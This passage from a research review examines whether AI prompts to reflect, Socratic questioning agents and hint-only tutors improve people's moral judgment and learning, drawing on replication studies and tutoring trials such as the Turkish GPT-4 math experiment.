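As in the test of delayed verdicts described earlier, the chatbot would argue for one side with half the participants and for the other side with the rest. The most important comparison is between strong and weak reasons, because people who only check quickly for obvious faults should accept both. The group that got no advice would show how much people change their judgments just from reading the case again. The group that got reasons alone would show how much reasons change people's judgments when there is no verdict to defer to.

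The experiment would need about 830 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between them, assuming answers vary as much as they did in the third experiment by Landes and colleagues. That experiment had about 220 people in each group.

Next, the researchers would tell participants that a coin toss had decided which side the chatbot argued for, and ask for their answers again. This would remove any reason to defer to the verdict but leave the arguments unchanged. People who had weighed the arguments should mostly keep their new view, while people who had deferred should tend to return to their old one. Some who had deferred would keep the new view out of stubbornness, and the researchers could estimate how many from the group that got only a verdict.

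A week later, everyone would judge two new cases without help. In one, a nurse confuses two similar-looking syringes, so the argument about labels applies again. In the other, a nurse ignores a clear warning, so the argument doesn't apply. Someone who had understood the argument would use it only in the first case.

At least some of the decisions should also have real consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made a decision about helping others, with real incentives, after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what people did overall. If that holds more widely, experiments with hypothetical decisions overstate how much people defer when they have something to lose. Researchers could test this by asking paid participants how much of their payment to give to charity,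 with a chatbot arguing for a larger or smaller gift.

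## Does being asked to reflect improve moral judgment?

People often accept an AI's moral advice after only a quick check, so one alternative is for the AI to ask questions that make them think. The case for this usually treats three separate claims as one: that reflection changes people's moral judgments, that it improves them, and that it makes them more the person's own. Suppose the pharmacist means to report her colleague, thinks for two minutes because a chatbot asked her to, and decides to keep quiet. Her judgment has changed, and it has improved if she noticed something important, but not if she only found a respectable excuse. It is more her own only if the reasons she came up with are the ones that led her to change her mind.

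Psychologists have mostly tested the first claim, sometimes the second, and hardly ever the third.

### Two minutes with a strong argument

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) reported what looked like good evidence for the second claim. Participants read about Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother who have sex once while traveling together. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Each participant then read one of two arguments in the couple's defense. The strong argument was that disgust at incest probably evolved because children of close relatives were less likely to survive. Julie and Mark could not have conceived a child, so disgust alone can't show that they did wrong. The weak argument was that sex is the highest expression of love, so the world would contain more love if more siblings slept together.

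Some participants rated the couple's behavior immediately, while others had time to think first. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only among those who had time to think. Since good judges respond to the strength of an argument, the extra time seems to have improved people's judgment and not just changed it.

The effect was small, and it came from a sample of 142 people. A group of psychology students at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic tried to repeat it with 347 fellow students, who either answered at once or waited two minutes. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, give these average ratings, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable):

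| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Advantage of the strong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Answered after two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The strong argument had hardly any advantage over the weak one, and time to think didn't increase it. If ratings in the original experiment were about as spread out as the Czech ratings, its result implies that thinking time widened the gap between the two arguments by roughly 1.2 points. The Czech estimate is zero, give or take about 0.6. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, 2022) reports both this attempt and a second one with 717 participants. In the second, the strong argument did slightly better than the weak one, but time to think again didn't increase its advantage.

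The Czech students condemned Julie and Mark more harshly than the original participants had, and 35% of those in the first attempt chose the lowest possible rating. Views this firm may be hard to change with any argument. The strong argument is also weaker than its label suggests. It shows that disgust is a poor reason to condemn the couple, but it doesn't address other reasons, such as worry about what a secret like this does to a family. A participant could have thought hard for two minutes and reasonably kept the same view.

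The original paper's other experiment has also failed to replicate. In it, participants who first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems with tempting wrong answers, made more utilitarian judgments about moral dilemmas. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper's findings, at least one of which repeated this experiment. Even a successful replication would have supported only the first claim, because more utilitarian judgments are better only if utilitarianism is right.

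Other ways of giving people more or less time to think have had little effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, about 1,100 people answered moral dilemmas either under time pressure or after a delay. They gave the utilitarian answer 48.6% of the time under pressure and 45.3% after the delay, a difference that could be due to chance. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes the evidence linking reflection to utilitarian judgment as much less consistent than researchers' selective citations suggest. In *Brief Changes to the Situation Don't Have Much Impact on Judgments* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Knobe concludes from psychology's failed replications that many brief interventions have little effect on judgments, though researchers once expected them to matter. He includes attempts to make people reason more among these interventions.

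### Thinking about reasons

Extra time may do little because people can use it in different ways. In *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) told people what to think about. In their first two experiments, half the participants had to think about reasons that would justify their answers, and the other half went with their gut reactions.

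The researchers used 12 scenarios, each in four versions. A moral norm forbade the action in two versions and called for it in the other two. Within each pair, the action's benefits outweighed its costs in one version but not in the other. This let them separate influences that the trolley problem mixes together. Their model treats each answer as if the person follows the consequences with probability *C*. If not, the person follows the norm with probability *N*. If the person follows neither, they prefer inaction with probability *I*. In a trolley-like version, where a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, someone therefore approves of the action with probability *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

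Thinking about reasons reliably raised *N* but had no consistent effect on *C* or *I*. People paid more attention to moral norms, without consistently changing how much attention they paid to consequences. In the third experiment, thinking about reasons also raised *N* compared with a group that thought about their intuitions. The effect depended on what people thought about, and differences in how long they took didn't explain it.

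So reflection can change moral judgments when people reflect on something specific. Whether the changes are improvements depends on how much weight norms deserve, which moral philosophers disagree about. Participants in the first experiment were also told that they would have to justify some of their answers later. "Killing is wrong" is easier to say to a stranger than "one death is better than five", so they may have leaned toward the answers they could most easily defend.

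An experiment outside ethics shows that asking people to reflect can make their judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated fairly well with the experts' (0.55). The correlation was much weaker (0.11) for students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argue that people focus on features that are easy to put into words, even when those features have little to do with how much they like the jam.

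Later work suggests that the harm depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons also made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating factual quantities. Moral problems contain both kinds of task. Having to spell out how likely the error is to happen again may help the pharmacist. But if she has to justify herself, she may also give too much weight to the hospital's rules, which she can quote, and too little to her unease about going behind a friend's back, which she can't easily explain.

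### Order and wording

A fairer test of improvement is whether reflection makes people's moral judgments less sensitive to irrelevant differences, because it doesn't require agreement about which answer is right. Prompted reflection has failed most clearly on this test.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their answers about as much as it affected other people's. A follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were told to consider, after reading each case, arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They had to wait 15 seconds before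 answering, and they took about twice as long as the other half.

The participants read two trolley-type cases, one about diverting a runaway boxcar and the other about either pushing a hiker in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), they rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. The order also affected whether they treated the cases alike. Among participants whose other case was pushing, 24% rated both cases the same when they read about diverting first, compared with 45% when they read about pushing first.

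Reflection changed people's answers. Those told to reflect gave both cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest, and judged pushing and dropping more harshly. But the order of the cases affected them just as much as it affected the others. This is one of the clearest examples in the literature of reflection changing judgments without improving them, at least as measured by order effects.

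Wording also affected people's choices. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. They can save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved. The figures for the non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Being told to consider other ways of describing the case made no detectable difference in either group, and neither did familiarity with this kind of problem.

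One objection is that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the safe option sensible under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have the same effect whenever it appears, and it didn't. Each participant also read a similar scenario with the opposite wording, and their answers to the second scenario moved closer to an even split. The wording therefore mattered less to people who had just seen the other version, though some of them may only have wanted to look consistent. Still, a chatbot that tells the pharmacist to imagine other descriptions of her problem may achieve nothing, while one that writes out a second description and shows it to her may help.

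The finding about wording has held up. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study of five framing effects, found that moral philosophers were still clearly susceptible to the version about lives saved and lost. Philosophers seemed to do better than other people on a simpler case, in which the question mentioned either the swimmers an action would save or the fisherman it would kill, but that advantage might not hold up under a stricter statistical test. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) also considers the framing research solid. The finding about reflection has been tested less, and 15 seconds is a short time to reflect.

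### Reasons that come after the judgment

One theory predicts most of these failures. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments usually come from quick, automatic intuitions, and that people reason mainly to justify them afterwards. If he is right, asking the pharmacist to reflect will mostly produce a better defense of what she already felt. This would also weaken the third claim, because her stated reasons would not be the ones that produced her judgment.

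Haidt's most famous evidence came from interviews about Julie and Mark, fictional siblings who have sex. Interviewees condemned the couple for reasons the story had already ruled out, such as the risk of a disabled child. When the interviewer pointed this out, many dropped the reason but still condemned the couple. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

Moral dumbfounding now looks less common than it once did. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* reports that a stricter procedure reduces it to about zero. Many people don't believe the story's assurance that nobody was harmed, so they still see harm as a reason for their judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* mentions another explanation, that dumbfounding reflects social norms about how people are supposed to argue.

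Haidt's account also seems to fit some moral principles better than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles that appear to guide people's judgments: that harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act, that harm used as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. When participants explained their judgments, they generally cited the principles about action and physical contact, but not the one about harm as a means. Questions are more likely to help people examine a principle they can put into words than one they use without knowing it.

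A questioner could check whether a person's decision depends on the reason they give. Suppose the pharmacist says she will keep quiet because the nurse noticed the mistake in time. The chatbot could ask what she would do if the patient had taken the drug and recovered. If she would still keep quiet, the nurse's noticing wasn't her reason, or at least not her only one. This uses Haidt's interview technique to help the person deciding, and it tests ownership more directly than asking people whether a decision feels like theirs.

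It matters whether people reflect before or after they answer. Ng and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Stanley and colleagues, in which people answered a moral dilemma and then evaluated reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. They rarely changed their answers, whichever reasons they considered. This is a problem for both the Socratic assistant and the delayed verdict, because a user who answers first may then stop thinking about the case. A chatbot could instead ask what matters in the case before asking what the user would do.

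In Haidt's theory, people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition, but someone else's argument can give them a new one. A chatbot's questions might do the same if they bring up something the user hadn't thought of.

### Questions with a hint in them

*Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an MIT Media Lab experiment in which 204 people judged whether arguments about socially divisive topics were logically valid. (The project's web page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives the number as 210.) One group had no help, one had an AI that explained whether the argument was valid and why, and one had an AI that turned the relevant information into a question. The group that got questions was better at recognizing flawed arguments than either of the others, even though the AI that gave explanations was always correct.

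Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of an argument that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing a game. About half of the participants judged the argument correctly when the AI made a statement. Around 70% spotted the faulty generalization when the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays will be aggressive.

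This is the best evidence so far that an AI's questions can improve reasoning more than its answers do, but the experiment tested logic, not morality. Every argument had a right answer, which the AI used to write a question that pointed to the flaw. The pharmacist's chatbot has no such answer to work from. People also improved at spotting bad arguments, which a question could achieve just by making them suspicious. That would be less welcome if they began to distrust good arguments too. The project page reports that people who got questions wanted more information before making up their minds. That is a modest sign of independence, but it doesn't show that they understood the issue better. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, which recommends the technique to designers, warns that measures against overreliance on AI can backfire and need testing with users.

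Evidence on moral reasoning itself comes from classrooms. *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) combined 55 studies of moral education programs that used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and rank the considerations that bear on it. People who rank general moral principles highly get high scores. Programs in which students discussed moral dilemmas raised scores by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. Ordinary academic courses raised them by 0.09, and programs shorter than three weeks had little effect.

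The test defines good judgment by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people progress from self-interest, through loyalty and law, to universal principles. So someone who thinks carefully and concludes that loyalty to a friend comes first will score lower than someone who recites a principle. People can also raise their scores without judging any better. Emler, Renwick and Malone showed in 1983 that moderate and right-wing students scored higher when asked to answer as a left-wing radical would.

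The classroom results also don't isolate the effect of reflection, because students in these programs heard one another's arguments, had to answer objections, and did this for weeks. Deliberative polls, in which people read, think and talk before answering again, offer a better chance to find out which of these factors matters.

### Agents that won't give advice

Researchers have begun to build AI agents that ask questions and refuse to advise. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to leave a job, have a child or end a relationship. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then answered an agent's questions for at least ten turns.

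The agent sorts each thought into one of three main kinds: feelings and values, outside facts and constraints, or past experience. It then scores each kind by adding the number of thoughts to the number of details the user has given about them. Suppose the pharmacist has said that the rules require a report, that her colleague has had a bad month and that the nurse noticed the mistake, and has added two details about these facts. The three thoughts and two details would give outside facts a score of 5. One mention of guilt would give feelings a score of 1, and past experience would score 0. The agent would then either broaden her thinking by asking whether she had been through anything similar, or deepen it by asking her to say more about the guilt.

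The researchers compared Reflecti-Mate with a simpler agent that used the same language model and pursued the same goals but kept no such record. Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72% agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of those who used the simpler agent. The two agents did about equally well at helping people elaborate on their thoughts (72% and 79%). The researchers also counted words associated with reasoning, emotion and intuition. Users of the simpler agent used mostly reasoning words, while Reflecti-Mate users mixed the three types more evenly.

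The experiment measured users' impressions and vocabulary, not their judgment, and an agent that asks about feelings will naturally get more words about feelings. Nobody had to reach a decision, so the researchers could not check whether anyone chose better, and most topics were more personal than moral. Both agents asked questions, so the experiment can't show whether questions work better than advice.

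The researchers also claim that Reflecti-Mate respected people's own thinking styles, while the simpler agent pushed everyone toward the same style. If true, this would matter for the third claim. But they grouped people by how they wrote at the start, and people selected for extreme first scores tend to score closer to average the second time. Among those who wrote most emotionally at the start, emotional language fell by about the same amount with either agent.

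Their next study, *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), came closer to the question of ownership. Whenever the agent was about to change the subject, it stopped, told the user which kind of thought had dominated, and asked why. The 62 users gave 232 explanations. In 28% of them, users said they had deliberately concentrated on something because it mattered most. In 20%, they recognized a habit of their own, such as rationalizing negative emotions instead of facing them. Users often explained the same pattern differently, so an agent that changes the subject without asking will sometimes interrupt someone who is concentrating on it deliberately. Asking seems a sensible precaution, although this study didn't measure the quality of users' judgment either.

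Some people don't want this kind of help. Ten of the 128 participants in the first study complained that the agent only asked questions, or said they had expected advice as well.

### When reflection is likely to help

Ng and colleagues compared two kinds of reflection on the same moral cases, but their results don't show which kind led to better judgments. Any list of conditions that make reflection helpful is therefore partly guesswork. The best-supported condition is that people have something new to consider. General instructions to think harder didn't reduce the effects of order and wording, even among specialists in ethics, whereas seeing a case described the other way did reduce the effect of wording. In the MIT experiment, the helpful questions pointed to a particular flaw. But new material isn't always enough. The strong argument about Julie and Mark was presumably new to most of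 the Czech students, yet it hardly changed their judgments. New considerations may do more for someone like the pharmacist, who is undecided and whose problem partly depends on facts she has overlooked.

Feedback is a plausible second condition. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias where reflection alone did not. Nobody can tell people whether they were right on contested moral questions, but a chatbot can tell the pharmacist that she has misread a rule or given different answers to two cases she says are alike. It could also ask her months later whether the label caused another mistake. Tutoring, where the answers are known, is an easier place to study whether this kind of feedback builds lasting skill.

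A few extra minutes to think matter less than one might expect. Two minutes made no difference in the Czech experiments, and the effect of thinking about reasons didn't depend on how long people took. Weeks of classroom discussion did seem to help, but students also hear more arguments and replies over that time. It is probably more important for a chatbot to ask its questions before the user has committed to a view than to make her wait.

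### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments compares verdicts with questions on moral cases. A fair comparison would have to give both groups the same information. If one chatbot tells the pharmacist that the two labels look alike and recommends a report, while the other asks only what matters to her, any difference might come from the fact about the labels. Four groups would separate the possibilities:

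1. People in the first group reread the case, without any AI.
2. The second group learns about the labels and gets a verdict.
3. The third learns about the labels and gets a question, such as what they mean for the next patient.
4. The fourth gets only open questions, with no new information.

Comparing the second group with the third would show what the verdict adds or takes away. Comparing the third with the fourth would show how much depends on the new information.

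The AI would also have to be wrong some of the time. Danry and colleagues used an AI that was never wrong, so their study can't show whether questions protect people from bad guidance. In some cases, the chatbot should therefore rely on a consideration that people of every moral outlook agree is irrelevant, such as the colleague's hometown. If the chatbot's way of helping is good, people would still be able to dismiss that consideration.

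The most important measurements should come after the help has ended. If the researchers test for wording effects while the AI is advising people, an AI that gives the same verdict under both wordings will make anyone who follows it look consistent, including people who haven't thought at all. On new cases without the AI, only people who have learned something will do better. If ordinary wording effects are as large as the 40-point gap among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's non-philosophers, and one form of help halves that gap while the other doesn't change it, the researchers would need about 165 people for each combination of help and wording, or 660 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

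The researchers could test whether the judgments are people's own by asking each person for their main reason and then changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. Someone who would report the error because the labels are confusing should hesitate, or at least need another reason, once the labels are clearly different. If people who got questions adjusted their judgments this way more often than people who got verdicts, that would be the first good evidence for the third claim.

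The researchers should also record how long each conversation takes and how many people abandon it, because people who leave before answering the questions can't benefit from them.

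## Does help that withholds answers build skill? Evidence from tutoring

Tutoring researchers have already run the kind of experiment that is missing for moral judgment. They have an AI give some students answers and others hints, then take the AI away and test everyone. But the students work on math and programming problems, which have right answers, so it is less clear how much the findings apply to a pharmacist deciding whether to report a friend.

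### Why help can raise scores today and lower them tomorrow

Suppose two trainee pharmacists each practice ten dose calculations. The first works alone and gets six right, after catching a couple of mistakes by checking her units. The second asks a chatbot for every answer and gets all ten right. The first will probably do better on a test without the chatbot the next day, because only she has practiced setting up calculations and finding her own mistakes.

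Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the quality of the work someone produces with help (*Y*) from the change in how well they perform without it (Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀). *K*₀ is their unaided performance at the start, and *K*₁ is their unaided performance after using the AI for a while. A correct answer raises *Y* at once, but it also spares the person the effort of recalling a method, trying it and correcting it. Psychologists call such efforts "desirable difficulties" because they make practice harder but often make learning last longer. A good question leaves that effort to the person, so it can lower *Y* at first but raise *K*₁ later.

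Fan also distinguishes the help a designer provides from the thinking a user does. A student may click through hints without reading them, or take a full answer and check every line. Researchers can randomly assign the kind of help but not the thinking. So when a trial shows that one kind of help leads to more learning, the evidence that it worked by making students think more is usually weaker than the evidence for the result itself.

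### A math tutor with and without the answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute math sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced and then took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

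The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had plain GPT-4, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints and never the full solution. It prompted students to show their work first, revealed as little as possible, and gave more help only if they were still struggling.

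The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports scores as a share of the available marks. Adding the estimated effects to the average of the group without AI gives these results:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving GPT-4 | 65% | 32% |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and didn't detectably change exam scores. The reported margins of error put the exam-score loss from plain GPT-4 between 3% and 30%, and the effect of the hint-giving version between a 9% loss and a 7% gain.

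This trial shows only that hints prevented most of the harm, although people often cite it as evidence that hints help students learn. Students with the hint-giving version scored more than twice as high in practice as students with books, but did no better on the exam. Schools whose students already use ordinary chatbots for homework therefore have good reason to prefer the hint-giving version, but the trial gives schools whose students use books no reason to expect better exam results from switching.

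The trial shows that students with plain GPT-4 learned less from a practice session than their classmates did. It doesn't show deskilling, which would mean losing an ability they had before the session.

The students misjudged these effects. Those who had used plain GPT-4 didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done significantly better. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an AI helped them learn, as they are with moral advice.

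### What came with the hints

The difference between the two versions may not be due only to withholding the answer, because the hint-giving version also had material that plain GPT-4 lacked. For each practice problem, teachers had supplied the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and advice on how to respond to them. For example, one problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. If a student said the slope was 2, the AI was supposed to point out that the equation wasn't yet in slope-intercept form. The hint-giving version also told students whether their answers were correct.

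Plain GPT-4 was given only the problem, and it often got the answer wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time. These errors probably explain most of the difference in practice scores between plain GPT-4 and the hint-giving version. For problems that plain GPT-4 always got right, the researchers' statistical model implies that it raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, compared with 34 for the hint-giving version.

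Bastani and colleagues think copying is a better explanation for the poor exam results than students learning bad methods from GPT-4's wrong answers. They found no sign that GPT-4's reasoning errors carried over to the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who were following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students most often used plain GPT-4 to ask for the answer.

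This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. For problems that plain GPT-4 always got right, the estimated harm is 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 9 to a gain of about 2. To isolate the effect of withholding answers, the researchers would have needed another version of the AI that had the same material from teachers but gave the correct solution whenever a student asked.

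### Tutors that raised unassisted scores

Other trials have found gains. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial with 770 high school students learning Python, in which a new tutoring system raised scores on an end-of-semester exam by 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers attribute the gain to an algorithm that chose each student's next problem, which got students more engaged in practice, and not to the way the chatbot gave help.

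The trial that best fits the hopes for a Socratic assistant comes from Google and the learning platform Eedi. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools worked through short units of math questions. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching and instructed to use questions to help students find their own mistakes.

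The most informative result is how often students then got the first question of the next unit right, since it covered a new topic and they had no help with it. They answered it correctly 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so it may have been no better. Its 10-point advantage over prewritten hints is much more certain.

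But a human tutor read every LearnLM message before it went out and could change or replace it. The tutors sent 76% of the messages with little or no change. The most common reason for editing (44% of edits) was pacing, often because a student was losing patience with the questions. One tutor described students who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking how they had got there. The trial therefore tested a Socratic tutor with a person on hand to stop the questions. It also had no AI that simply explained things, so it can't show that the questions caused the gain.

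*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors that had no limits on what they could explain. 2,383 people took a 27-question practice test for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test alone. People who had an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), which is nearly two more correct answers. Human tutoring produced about the same gain.

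So an AI can build skill, at least for an hour or so, even when no rule stops it from giving answers. Different comparison groups explain much of the apparent conflict with the Turkish result. The Turkish students without AI spent the time practicing from books, while the GRE group without a tutor learned nothing relevant. An hour with a good textbook might have raised GRE scores too.

The kind of help people ask for may affect their learning more than limits on what the AI will provide. Fan reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions. But people chose what to ask, and those who ask for explanations may learn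 more anyway.

### When questions get in the way

A tutor can also withhold too much. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) had 132 students in an introductory programming course write one short program and debug two others, with help from one of four AI assistants. Two were Socratic and could only ask questions. The other two gave brief, direct explanations but never the finished code. One assistant of each kind could see the problem and the student's code, and the other had only what the student told it.

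Students rated the Socratic assistant that could see their work as the least helpful for finishing the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5, while the other three assistants scored between 4.1 and 4.3. This is surprising, because an assistant that can see students' work ought to ask better questions. Perhaps students found it more irritating to be questioned by an assistant that could obviously see what was wrong, and one student called it "super rigid".

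Low ratings don't prove that students learned less, since people can badly misjudge their own learning, as the students in Turkey did. But a small test of understanding also favored the direct assistant. When asked to explain the bug in one of the programs, about 64% of students with a direct assistant explained it fully, compared with 49% of those with a Socratic one. A rough 95% interval for this gap runs from −2 to +32 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Chance could also explain why 23% of students with the lowest-rated assistant turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups.

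All four assistants withheld the full solution, so this trial is evidence against asking only questions, but not against giving hints or partial explanations.

Questions may help most when a student first gets stuck, and less with every further turn the student stays stuck. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, a study of 1,260 sessions in which college students planned solutions to chemistry problems with an AI tutor that was never supposed to solve them. When one of the tutor's scripted questions had failed, asking it again led to a fully correct reply 28% of the time, while addressing the student's error instead did so 40% of the time.

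These are correlations, and the tutor may have addressed errors mainly when they were easy to fix. Still, they are consistent with the human tutors' decisions to cut the questioning short in the UK trial. They also suggest that a rule against giving answers isn't enough. The researchers took 150 moments when students were stuck and replayed them to an AI whose only added rule was not to answer directly. It asked another question every time.

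People also need to know how to act on a reflective question. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) followed 329 students through a semester-long university course in design and programming. The students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI commented on their drafts. One group got directive feedback, which named a weakness and proposed a change. Another got prompts to reflect, for example on whether a question would make sense to someone who hadn't read the answer options. A third got a mix of the two.

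Fan reports that students who got the mixture revised their drafts most often, at 27.5%, and that the odds of a revision were about three times as high after directive feedback as after reflective prompts. But the finished work was about equally good in all three groups. The trial shows that people act more readily on a suggestion than on a question, which is useful to know when someone has to act soon. It didn't test what students could do later without feedback, so it doesn't show which of the two teaches them more.

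Making reflection optional may not work either. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), a later study of feedback on students' drafts, students who could ask for AI help skipped it on 99% of drafts. Students revised far more when the feedback was a built-in step.

### Judging your own work first

In the tutoring trial closest to moral judgment, students had to argue for a conclusion. Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, studied 1,176 first-year science students at four universities. Three times over ten weeks, they wrote an argument of several hundred words, got feedback and revised it. Graders scored the claim, evidence, reasoning, and how well the student dealt with limitations and alternative explanations, and many different arguments could earn full marks.

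Ates randomly assigned whole course sections to one of four kinds of feedback. In the first, an AI based on GPT-5 criticized students' drafts immediately. In the second, students judged their own drafts against the grading criteria before seeing the AI's criticism. The third combined self-evaluation, classmates' comments and the AI's criticism, and the fourth used only classmates' comments. In the last week, all students wrote an argument on a new topic, under supervision and without AI.

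Students who first judged their own work, with or without classmates' comments, wrote better arguments on this final test than students who went straight to the AI's criticism. This is the best support so far for the idea behind the delayed verdict. It is also one of the few results in this field from a large randomized trial with a delayed test and a task without a single right answer.

However, Ates points out that the advantage may come from the extra time and effort that self-evaluation took. Students who spent the same time judging their drafts *after* reading the AI's criticism might have learned just as much. The AI was also not allowed to rewrite the text, so it never gave students an argument to copy. A chatbot that asks the pharmacist for her view and then says what it would do gives her both a criticism and an alternative, and the alternative may undo some of the benefit of the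 criticism.

### Four weeks of conversations about fake news

The previous trials involved students taking courses or preparing for exams. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested adults on something closer to everyday judgment, telling real news from fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged which of four headlines with pictures were real. Half were fake. They then discussed each one with an AI and judged it again, before judging new items without help.

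The AI searched the web, looked at the picture, gave reasoned verdicts, and tried to persuade people who were wrong. Accuracy on the items people discussed with it rose by about 21 percentage points, and people who had started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

Participants' ability to judge new items didn't improve. Their accuracy on the items they judged alone after talking to the AI was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session, with a 95% interval from −15.3 to +1.7, so it may not have changed.

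The study had no group that judged the same kinds of items for four weeks without an AI, so it can't show that the AI made anyone worse. Boredom, tiredness or harder items in the last session could also explain the decline. The evidence that participants didn't improve is stronger, since even a small gain in skill from a dozen conversations should have offset some of the decline. Eighteen participants nevertheless went from doubting the AI to trusting it, and some said it had taught them to spot fakes.

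Rani and colleagues also examined which of the AI's behaviors correlated with better judgment. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (*r* = −0.18) and better on new fakes afterwards (*r* = 0.29). The theory of desirable difficulties predicts this pattern, but these correlations don't show that Socratic AI improves judgment.

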